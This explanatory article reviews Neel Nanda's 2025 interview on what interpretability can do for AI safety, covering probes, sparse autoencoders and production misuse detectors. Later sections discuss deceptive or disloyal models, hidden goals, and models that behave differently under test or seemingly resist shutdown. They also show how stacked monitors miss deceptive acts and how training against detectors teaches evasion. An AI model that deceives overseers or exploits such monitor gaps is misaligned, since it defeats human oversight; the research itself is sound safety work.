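# Neel Nanda's 2025 80,000 Hours interview on what interpretability can and cannot do for AI safety

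## What did Nanda argue, and what had changed his mind?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that uses a model's internal numbers to understand how and why the model behaves as it does. Many researchers in the field hope this will help people decide which AI systems to trust, since a system's outward behaviour may not be enough to judge by. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2025 he gave a long interview to Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers addressing large global problems. Nanda explained why he had given up the field's most ambitious aim and why he was still staying in the field.

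Wiblin dates the recording to 17 and 21 July 2025, and the podcast released it on 8 September. The interview has circulated under two titles, so the surest way to find it is by its episode number, which 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* lists as 222. Nanda was 26 and had been in the field for four or five years, partly at the AI company Anthropic.

Nanda had once hoped researchers might understand everything important that happens inside a model. By mid-2025 he no longer saw a realistic way to do that, so he no longer expected anyone to prove from a model's internals that it is not deceptive. But he thought partial understanding was already useful for safety and could become much more useful.

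### Numbers without labels

Developers train a language model rather than design its inner workings. They run a simple, flexible procedure over an enormous amount of text, adjusting the model's numbers after each example to bring its output slightly closer to the desired one. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Nanda compares this to evolution, which also works by small nudges and does not favor results that people can understand. Biologists have still learned a great deal about organisms without laws as tidy as those of physics, and he wants interpretability to be the biology of AI.

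The phrase "black box" is only half right for such a system. Anyone who has the model can inspect its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. The arithmetic connecting them is simple, but nobody has a key to what the numbers mean.

Much of the work of finding one relies on the observation that a concept often corresponds to a direction. Nanda calls this an incredibly valuable heuristic, though perhaps not a universal one. A list of activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Moving the point in one direction might correspond to happy versus sad, and moving it in another to noun versus verb.

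His illustration is a flat plane on which the meaningful directions happen to be the diagonals. To put numbers on it, suppose a model has just two activations, x and y, and marks one concept by moving a step right and a step up, and another by moving a step left and a step up. A text that contains only the first concept gives (1, 1), one that contains only the second gives (−1, 1), and one that contains both gives (0, 2). Neither activation is easy to interpret alone, because y rises for both concepts and x is 0 whether both are present or neither is. But x + y is 2 when the first concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and y − x tracks the second concept in the same way. Turning the axes by 45 degrees therefore gives each concept its own axis.

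A neuron, a single unit of the network, is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as y does here. Real models are harder to interpret than the plane because they seem to compress millions of concepts into far fewer numbers. The directions therefore can't all be at right angles, so measuring one also picks up some of the others. The two main tools for finding directions are linear probes, which learn a direction for a chosen concept from labelled examples, and sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions without labels.

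Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can also rerun the same "brain" with one thing changed. In Nanda's example, a researcher asks the model which sport Michael Jordan plays and saves the activations, then asks the same question about the baseball player Babe Ruth. During the second run, the researcher overwrites the activations in one part of the model with those saved from the first. That part then computes as though the question were about Jordan, while the rest of the model is still given the question about Ruth. If the answer switches to basketball, the overwritten part carries the relevant knowledge. If the answer stays the same, the researcher tries another part. This technique, called activation patching, lets researchers use a controlled experiment to test a hunch about where a model stores something.

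### The case for ambition

Nanda came to the field having heard that neural networks were inscrutable, which he found depressing and plausible. Chris Olah's work on image models changed his mind. Olah, later his boss at Anthropic, had looked inside these models with colleagues and found neurons that responded to recognisable things, including curves and pictures related to Donald Trump. *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, argued more generally that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the same series, said that if every neuron had a meaning and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to reverse engineering the whole network.

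*Curve Circuits* (2021) gave some support to that hope. Its researchers read the curve-detecting algorithm out of the parameters of an image model called InceptionV1. They then built artificial curve neurons by hand on the same principles, which was a stricter test of their explanation than whether it sounded plausible. The handmade neurons responded much as the natural ones did across a range of curvatures and orientations.

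Nanda's own contribution concerned modular addition, in which the count returns to zero after a fixed number, as on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, where 100 + 20 is 7. The one-layer network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

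Nanda went through the parameters to find out what it had learned, and found trigonometry. The network places each number on a circle, so that the number a becomes an angle wa, where w is a whole multiple k of 2π/113. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine. To add a and b it combines the two angles by the schoolbook identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its partner for sines. It then gives every candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer.

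One circle would not be enough in practice. Because 113 is prime, every choice of k puts some wrong answer only 1/113 of a turn from the right one. That wrong answer scores about 0.998, which is hard to tell from the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore runs the same calculation at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. The five waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

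Several checks supported this account. A formula with only those five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the formula's predictions had a lower error than the network's own. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they removed all the others. Nobody had programmed the algorithm into the network, and Nanda had not been looking for it. He concluded that it was worth finding out how far the approach would go, though he thought it might well fall short.

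Later work has not overturned the result, but it suggests that the word "fully" in the paper's abstract was too strong. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the 2023 analysis described the inputs and outputs of the network's main bank of 512 neurons, but not how those neurons turn one into the other. They explained this step for a closely related network, in which each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate an integral whose value is the cosine that the algorithm needs.

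That related network uses a different method, which *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) had identified. The network averages the two points on the circle and works from the average's position inside the circle, which avoids a multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then argued that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract procedure.

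So even a one-layer network with fewer than 13,000 possible inputs kept researchers busy for years, which is a bad sign for understanding frontier models. More encouragingly for optimists, some of the apparent disorder in models comes from the methods used to study them. Earlier analyses had suggested that networks use a messier, less readable algorithm for modular multiplication than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the apparent mess to the wrong choice of mathematical transform. Under the right one, the structure is clean and the network can be seen converting multiplication into addition.

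### Why he stopped expecting full understanding

Nanda described an accumulation of difficulties rather than one decisive failure. The first was already apparent in the modular addition result. Models use algorithms that nobody would think to look for, and a researcher who starts with the wrong expectation can easily find support for it. He had done this himself in a later paper on a related mathematical task, *A Toy Model of Universality*, where he gathered evidence for the hypothesis he started with. A second group showed that he had missed important things, and a third showed that both earlier accounts had. He told 80,000 Hours that he believes the third paper but is not entirely sure.

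Compression makes this worse, because any direction that researchers recover is likely to be the true one plus some noise. That is accurate enough to predict whether a model will refuse a request, but not for work that needs great precision. Researchers also often have no known correct answers to check their results against. A model that states a falsehood may be lying, honestly mistaken, or following a rule of thumb without any view of the matter, and researchers need to know which to test a lie detector.

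The main obstacle to understanding models completely seems to be that they do many things at once. A model asked which sport Michael Jordan played probably looks up the fact. The word "Jordan" may separately make "basketball" more likely, and so may the fact that basketball is a common sport. Some other process has to keep the answer in English. A complete explanation would have to cover all these influences for every answer. Nanda likens this to knowing a person well enough to say that he is speaking 1 per cent faster because he slept half an hour less than usual.

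None of this proves that full understanding is impossible, and Nanda presents it as a judgement about a messy record. One of his premises, that individual neurons are meaningful much less often than early researchers hoped, is now disputed. Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's co-authors on the original image work, is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence for tangled neurons and that most neurons are now understandable, even in very large models. Nanda objected that this stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

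Nanda said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". When asked about careers, he would not say that the expected value of entering the field had fallen substantially, since he had grown more hopeful about its modest branches as he lost hope in the ambitious one.

### What he wanted the field to do

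Those branches make up a rough portfolio. In applied interpretability, which he rates as low-risk and low-reward, researchers take practical problems they can attempt today, such as cheaply checking whether someone is trying to misuse a model, and test whether knowledge of the model's internals helps to solve them. He rates ambitious reverse engineering, the old programme of working out what the neurons do and how they fit together, as high-risk and high-reward.

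He puts model biology between them, with medium risk and medium reward. It studies high-level properties of a model, such as whether it has goals, whether it is deceptive, or why it did something odd. These questions are coarse, so somewhat imprecise tools can still answer them. Researchers can use any method, including questioning the model or reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Nanda thinks the field neglected such methods because of its history. Its few founders worked among sceptics who doubted that models' internals held anything useful, and they passed on a strong attachment to the most fine-grained kind of explanation.

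When asked how interpretability would help if human-level AI arrived around 2030, Nanda first gave the general argument he finds most convincing, that people are probably safer around a dangerous thing if they understand it. He then went through the stages at which a developer could use interpretability. He expects it to help more at the later stages than with making a model safe in the first place, which AI safety discussions tend to focus on.

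After building a model, a developer has to test whether it is safe, which depends partly on what happens inside it. Interpretability can also strengthen the developer's other evaluations. Models can often recognize tests, and some then behave differently, so researchers would like to detect that recognition or switch it off. The developer also has to monitor the model after release, and cost determines which methods are feasible. A monitor that cost as much to run as Google's model, Gemini, would double Google's budget for running the model. Linear probes are cheap enough to be candidates. Finally, when a model does something alarming, the developer needs to find out why. Nanda's team had recently investigated a model that seemed to resist being shut down, and concluded that it was confused about its instructions.

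All four uses are forms of diagnosis. He chose that emphasis deliberately, because developers already have many ways to change what a model does but very few ways to learn what is going on inside it. He compared diagnosis to an X-ray, which is worth taking even though it doesn't mend a broken leg. If a probe shows that someone is using a model to help make a biological weapon, the developer can simply turn the model off.

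He was equally firm that safety should not rely entirely on any of these uses. He wanted several layers of imperfect safeguards, with each covering gaps in the others, which Wiblin calls the "Swiss cheese" model. He also worried that listeners would draw the opposite conclusion, that the field should shrink drastically or close. He wanted some researchers to keep pursuing ambitious reverse engineering and said he would be delighted if they proved him wrong, but he thought too large a share of the field was doing it. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had shifted its own effort away from it. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

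## Which techniques have worked, and why did sparse autoencoders disappoint?

For most of 2024, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the most fashionable tool in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers hoped they would turn a model's unlabelled activations into a readable list of concepts, and Nanda's team invested heavily in them. Early in 2025, the team compared SAEs with linear probes, a much older and simpler technique, on a practical task, and the probes performed much better. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

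### Two ways to find a direction

To build a linear probe, a researcher first has to choose a concept. Suppose it is harmful requests. The researcher runs the model on many prompts labelled harmful or harmless and saves the activations x from one layer. Training then finds a list of weights w, one for each activation, and a constant b, so that the score

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The weights give the direction, and b sets the point at which the score changes from no to yes. In the earlier example of a model with two activations, weights of (1, 1) and b = −1 give a score of 1 when the first concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe costs almost nothing extra.

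A study led by Andy Arditi, whom Nanda was mentoring, found that a single direction of this kind represents whether a model will refuse a request. Probes can also catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Nanda's explanation is that, in the cases his team studied, the model still recognised that the request was harmful, but this recognition no longer led to a refusal. A probe on an earlier layer's activations can detect that recognition directly.

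An SAE is a separate small network, which researchers train on activations collected while the model reads an enormous amount of unlabelled text. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations x into a longer list of latents f. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has its own direction in the decoder, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent. In a common version, training minimises

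‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when latents are active and so pushes most of them to zero. λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Other versions keep only the few largest latents and set the rest to zero.

Someone then has to work out what each latent means, usually by having a language model read the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic's researchers applied an SAE to a tiny one-layer model and found three latents for Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. One responded specifically to ordinary text converted into Base64, rather than to random gibberish. Nanda said he would not have expected any of that.

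This kind of discovery takes a lot of resources. Nanda said Gemma Scope, his team's public collection of SAEs, took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as training GPT-3. SAEs also leave a lot out. A typical one has around 100,000 latents, and the largest he had seen had 12 to 16 million, which he thought was still too few to avoid this problem.

### Why sparse does not mean readable

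The sparsity penalty is based on the assumption that most concepts are irrelevant to most of what a model reads. For example, a model may know what the 80,000 Hours Podcast is, but that knowledge is rarely relevant. A direction that matters occasionally and is otherwise inactive is therefore a good candidate for a real concept. Nobody can write a formula for interpretability, so researchers train for sparsity, which has a precise definition, and hope that interpretability follows.

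To show how this goes wrong, Nanda uses two concepts, "starts with E" and "elephant". Both apply to the word "elephant", but only the first applies to "echo". Suppose their directions are at right angles, every direction has length 1, and the activations for "elephant" contain one unit of each. The readable solution uses two latents with a value of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. But since the word "elephant" always starts with E, the "elephant" latent can instead use the diagonal direction, which covers both concepts. One latent with a value of √2 reconstructs the activations equally well, for a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a latent that means "starts with E, except in the word elephant".

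Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption. They first reproduced it with four artificial concepts whose true directions they knew. The SAE recovered all four when the concepts occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept could occur only alongside another. In SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" but stayed inactive on the word "short". A latent for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

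Missing a first letter is harmless, but a latent that seemed to track deception could have similar hidden exceptions. Nanda adds that a large SAE might absorb "male scientist" into separate latents for Einstein, Feynman and others. Someone checking whether the model has registered that a person is male would then see only the Einstein latent.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes, several SAEs of increasing size share one list of latents, and each must reconstruct the activations using only the first part of the list. If "starts with E" comes early and "elephant" comes late, the smaller SAEs can't rely on the "elephant" latent to supply what "starts with E" leaves out. These SAEs are good at isolating and removing chosen concepts, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)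 notes that they still don't reliably produce the same useful latents across training runs.

### The test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published DeepMind's comparison in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, including requests that used a jailbreak. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 that were out of distribution, meaning they differed in kind from the training data. These results mattered most, because a detector that catches only the jailbreaks it was trained on is of little use. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks. Some only looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a harmful text.

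Detectors limited to a few meaningful SAE latents did worse on new data than detectors that could use every activation. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector with fewer inputs should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 out of distribution. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse out of distribution.

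The SAEs might have done poorly because their training data contained none of the chat model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on real chats closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also discarded relevant information. When the team trained an ordinary linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original x, the probe's out-of-distribution score fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with fine-tuned SAEs.

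It is hard to say exactly what went wrong. The SAEs may have failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or the model may have no such single concept, in which case the probe succeeded by blending many related concepts. Nanda thinks a blend is good enough if it catches harmful requests.

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the prompts and found that the harmful ones were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, so the probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAEs.

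*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), with Nanda as senior author, reports a much wider test, covering 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. The researchers concentrated on conditions in which they thought SAEs might help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted test data. Most comparisons tested whether a researcher choosing among several standard methods would do better with SAE probes as an additional option. Adding them brought no meaningful gain on average, and on shifted data SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99) but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

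This study also helps to explain an earlier, more favourable result. In 2024 Anthropic reported on its Transformer Circuits Thread that classifiers built on SAE latents could compete with those built on raw activations at detecting prompts related to bioweapons. That comparison used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes won on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent when they used only the last token (a word or part of a word). But the figure fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, which suggests that much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

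### What 0.999 does not mean

In the interview, Wiblin said he understood that probes could detect harmful intentions in an AI 99.9 per cent of the time. Nanda replied that this was "technically true" but that people would be more impressed than they should be. The statement is misleading partly because the probe detected harmful requests from users, not bad intentions in the model. The figure is also an AUROC of 0.999, which measures how reliably the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, not the share of harmful prompts it catches or the share of its alarms that are real.

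The second share can be tiny when misuse is rare. As an invented example, suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and its detector catches 99 per cent of the harmful prompts but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Invented example | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
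| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 per cent, even though the detector is excellent by the usual measure, AUROC. It scores about 0.9995 if the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. For half the alarms to be real, it could flag only about 1 harmless prompt in 10,000.

Developers who want to use probes on real traffic therefore pay most attention to false alarms. In the Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered ordinary AUROC unreliable for this purpose, so they used a version that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent and gives extra weight to the low end.

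### Finding what nobody thought to look for

SAEs have done better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Nanda's favourite example is an auditing game led by Sam Marks at Anthropic. The organisers trained a language model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to discover it, giving only some of them access to an SAE. Most of the teams succeeded, and one with an SAE won. Its New York member finished before the members on the Pacific coast had started work, so those members formed a separate team, which did less well.

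This is close to a task that matters for safety, since a developer may one day need to find out whether a model has a goal that nobody intended. It is weaker as evidence for SAEs, because a contest between a few teams can't separate the value of the tool from the skill of the person using it. Bartosz Cywiński, working with Nanda, later ran a simpler version in which a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. SAEs recovered the word a decent fraction of the time, but so did methods that didn't look inside the model.

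The evidence from hypothesis generation is firmer, because that field already had baselines for comparison. The aim is to find which features of a text predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Position*. An SAE first turns each headline into a short list of active latents. A statistical model then picks out the latents that best predict clicks, and a language model describes what the texts behind each one have in common. This gives a hypothesis in plain English, such as that headlines about protest get more clicks. In their tests, the SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including simply asking a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

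Peng and colleagues explain why SAEs can do well here and badly at detection. A detector has to be right about each new prompt, so a misfiring latent directly damages it. A hypothesis only has to suggest where to look, and researchers can then check it against the data without using the SAE again. They applied this method to records of which AI responses people prefer, which are used to train chat models, and found that toxic responses won surprisingly often. More recently, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used SAEs to discover signs of AI-written text and then built strong classifiers from them.

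A study of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, led by Lisa Schut and Been Kim, succeeded in a different way, by using the model to teach people something new. The researchers found chess problems that AlphaZero could solve but grandmasters, including former world champions, could not. They used these problems to teach the grandmasters a strategic concept that AlphaZero had developed on its own. The grandmasters learned it and felt they had gained a new idea. Nanda knew of no other case in which researchers had extracted superhuman knowledge from a model. He added that it had taken a lot of work and that chess is in many ways an easier setting than most.

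Nanda's rule of thumb is to use a probe when you know what you are looking for and can collect examples of it, and an SAE when you don't. He doesn't treat this as a strict rule. For example, 30 per cent of a deception dataset might be wrongly labelled, because lies are hard to tell from honest mistakes. An SAE might reveal the mislabelling, much as one revealed the question marks, and the researchers could then train a better probe.

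### Probes in production

When Nanda gave the interview, people had had little chance to attack probes in working products. He said a crucial question was how well probes would hold up in real use. Two companies have since partly answered it.

Cunningham and colleagues had already trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about making biological weapons. Their better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. Anthropic then deployed a linear probe that, according to its *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful check. The whole system adds about 1 per cent to the computation required, compared with 23.7 per cent for its predecessor. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused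 0.05 per cent of harmless queries.

Anthropic also had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak (a single strategy that works across many queries). This is encouraging, but they attacked the combined system, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would do alone.

DeepMind's results were less encouraging. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues, again including Nanda, tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A plain linear probe missed 14 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99 per cent of those in very long ones, because it averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. A harmful request that takes up 90 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one ten-thousandth of the average.

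One remedy is to use the highest score anywhere in the prompt, but a long prompt offers many chances for a false alarm. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts. The team's preferred design computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of ordinary long prompts. This design first transforms the activations with a small neural network, so it is no longer the simple formula w·x + b.

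These results informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. On an overall error measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, the preferred probe scored 2.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to do the same job, scored 2.0 per cent but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. The probe missed 26 per cent of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, compared with 14 per cent for the language model. It also missed 42 per cent of attacks that another AI model had disguised as part of a story, compared with 21 per cent for the language model. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

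## Can we tell whether an AI is loyal by reading its internals?

Google's and Anthropic's probes are designed to detect harmful requests, and people can check the results by reading the prompts. Disloyalty is harder to detect because a disloyal model would appear to cooperate while working against its developer, so it might behave exactly like an honest one in a test. Many people therefore hoped to detect disloyalty by examining the model's internals, because a deceptive model can say whatever its developer wants to hear but should find it much harder to fake its own computation.

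Nanda used to accept this argument. He rejected it in May 2025 in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* and defended that position in the interview two months later. He thinks neither interpretability nor any other method can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. He compared such a guarantee to promising that a particular person will never betray you. In his view, people had seen the flaws in judging a model by its behaviour and then assumed that interpretability had no equally deep flaws.

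His claim is narrower than the article's title suggests. He used "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he was mainly discussing superintelligence, AI far smarter than people. He expected earlier systems to be much easier to check, though still dangerous. He also acknowledged that huge numbers of AI systems doing research might find methods that people would not.

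### Why finding nothing proves little

Researchers often can't tell a model's lies from its mistakes, so one way to get labelled examples for a lie detector is to instruct a model to lie. But a model that lies on instruction may not be doing the same thing internally as one that deceives its developer unprompted, so a probe that is excellent at detecting instructed lies could still be poor at detecting unprompted deception.

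Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but they produce noisy and incomplete lists of concepts. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the list covered at most about 3 per cent of Sonnet's concepts.

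Even a complete list of a model's concepts might not include deception. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that there might be no neat "I'm lying to you right now" concept, because deception could emerge from many simple rules of thumb acting at once. For example, a coding model might tend to give answers that users like and to leave out details that seem unimportant. Neither habit is deceptive in itself, but together they could lead the model to hide a failed test. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the orderly part of a model rather than to its long tail of odd special cases, but he isn't sure.

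Deception could also be in a part of the model that researchers have not explained. Nanda asked whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of a model, or 99, or 99.99. One commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* said that existing explanations captured at most about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they addressed.

Another commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with any deception in it. Nanda agreed that this might help if anyone could do it, but he doubted that the understood part would be safe. Latents don't mean exactly what their labels suggest, and their precise values can carry extra information. Parts that make sense one at a time may also do something unexpected together.

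What researchers learn about one model may not apply to the next. Nanda expects models to keep representing concepts as directions, but he would not be surprised if reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, represented deception differently from ordinary ones. When a commenter pointed out that the safety organisation Apollo Research had built a deception probe that was reportedly 95 to 99 per cent accurate, Nanda replied that he would be "shocked" if probes could give more than 99 per cent confidence out of distribution on new generations of models. He worries less about small updates to a model already in use, because he expects updates to break interpretability tools only if they take a sizeable fraction of the computing power used for the original training.

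### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

These difficulties are worse because a single result can fit more than one explanation. Nanda's example is ROME, a study from David Bau's group on editing the facts a language model has stored. The researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to change more than the model's answer about where the tower is, because when asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome.

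Nanda compares the model's early layers to a database. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", these layers supply a record that includes its location, and later layers use that record to answer the question. The researchers' edit could have replaced the Paris record with a Rome record, which is the natural conclusion. It could also have left the Paris record in place and added ten Rome records that outweigh it. Either edit would produce train directions to Rome.

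Later researchers found a way to distinguish the two explanations. They told the edited model that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. It answered Rome. Replacing a fact about the tower should not affect the answer about Obama, but an overwhelming signal for "Rome" easily could.

Nanda still thinks the study was valuable, and its evidence that models connect related facts still stands. But the difference between replacing knowledge and drowning it out matters for safety, because suppressed knowledge is much easier to recover than knowledge that is gone. Some researchers try to make models forget dangerous knowledge. This field is called unlearning, but Nanda thinks it should be renamed "knowledge suppression". Similarly, a developer who edited a model until a deception test found nothing would not know whether the edit had removed the deception or only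 hidden it.

### What a positive finding is worth

Nanda's argument is a strong reason to doubt any claimed proof that a model contains no deception. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that interpretability could catch a deceptive model, and Nanda himself is more optimistic about catching one.

As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a check flags 80 of those along with 45 of the 900 honest ones. Of the 125 flagged models, 64 per cent are deceptive. Of the 875 that pass, about 2 per cent (20 models) are deceptive. Passing the check is therefore useful evidence of honesty, but far from a guarantee. The calculation also assumes that researchers know the check misses 20 per cent of deceptive models, which is hard to establish without already knowing which models are deceptive. The same uncertainty affects the flagged models, but a flag at least gives researchers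 a specific suspicion to investigate by other means.

Amodei has higher hopes for such findings and thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous. One commenter on Nanda's article works on AI control, which aims to keep even disloyal models from doing harm. The commenter doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people. The ROME study somewhat supports that doubt, since a sceptic could always propose a second explanation. An internal finding would probably persuade more people if it led researchers to bad behaviour that others could reproduce.

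Amodei also wrote in his essay that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but he worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He wanted companies to keep the scan out of training, because it would no longer be an independent check if they trained models to do well on it.

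Nanda shares that last concern. He thinks models would find it hard to hide from interpretability tools, mainly because they get little feedback on whether they have succeeded. But training a model against a detector would give it that feedback.

Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Nanda wrote his to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then added a correction when he realised that Amodei had not explicitly said so. They also set different standards. A scan that found most problems would meet Anthropic's goal but could still miss the one deceptive model that causes a catastrophe.

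With 2027 only weeks away, there is little sign that the field is close even to Anthropic's standard. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

### Combining imperfect checks

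Since no single method is good enough, Nanda wants developers to use a portfolio of them. He argues that even an interpretability method less accurate than the alternatives is worth adding if it makes different mistakes. The chance that two checks both miss a deceptive act is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose, as another invented example, that each of the two checks misses 20 per cent of deceptive acts. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If they always fail on the same acts, together they still miss 20 per cent, so the second check adds nothing.

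Real checks are probably only partly independent. A probe reads activations, while another monitor might read the model's written reasoning, so there is good reason to expect them to make different mistakes. But if researchers developed both using the same examples of deception, both might miss an unfamiliar kind. A model trying to avoid detection would also have reason to look for acts that every check misses, so developers shouldn't assume that the checks are independent.

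Cost is another problem. Nanda proposes running a cheap probe on every case and sending only the most suspicious 1 per cent to an expensive monitor, such as a second language model. This cuts the monitoring cost about 100-fold. Anthropic's safeguard against biological weapons has a similar design.

The more compute-intensive monitor never checks what the probe misses. A deceptive act is now caught only if both detect it, so neither check can make up for the other's misses. If each independently catches 80 per cent of deceptive acts, together they catch only 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8).

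| Invented example: each check misses 20% | Both checks see every case | Second check sees only what the first flags |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 4% missed | 36% missed |
| Failures always coincide | 20% missed | 20% missed |

So the same two checks can miss nine times as much when a developer arranges them to save money. The developer can reduce the misses by setting the probe to flag more cases, since a false alarm only leads to a second look. Sending the monitor a random sample of the unflagged cases would also help show what the probe misses, though the sample would contain few examples if deception were rare.

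### Reading what the model writes

For the first very powerful systems, Nanda probably preferred other methods to interpretability. He thought developers could gain more, and with less effort, by reading the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

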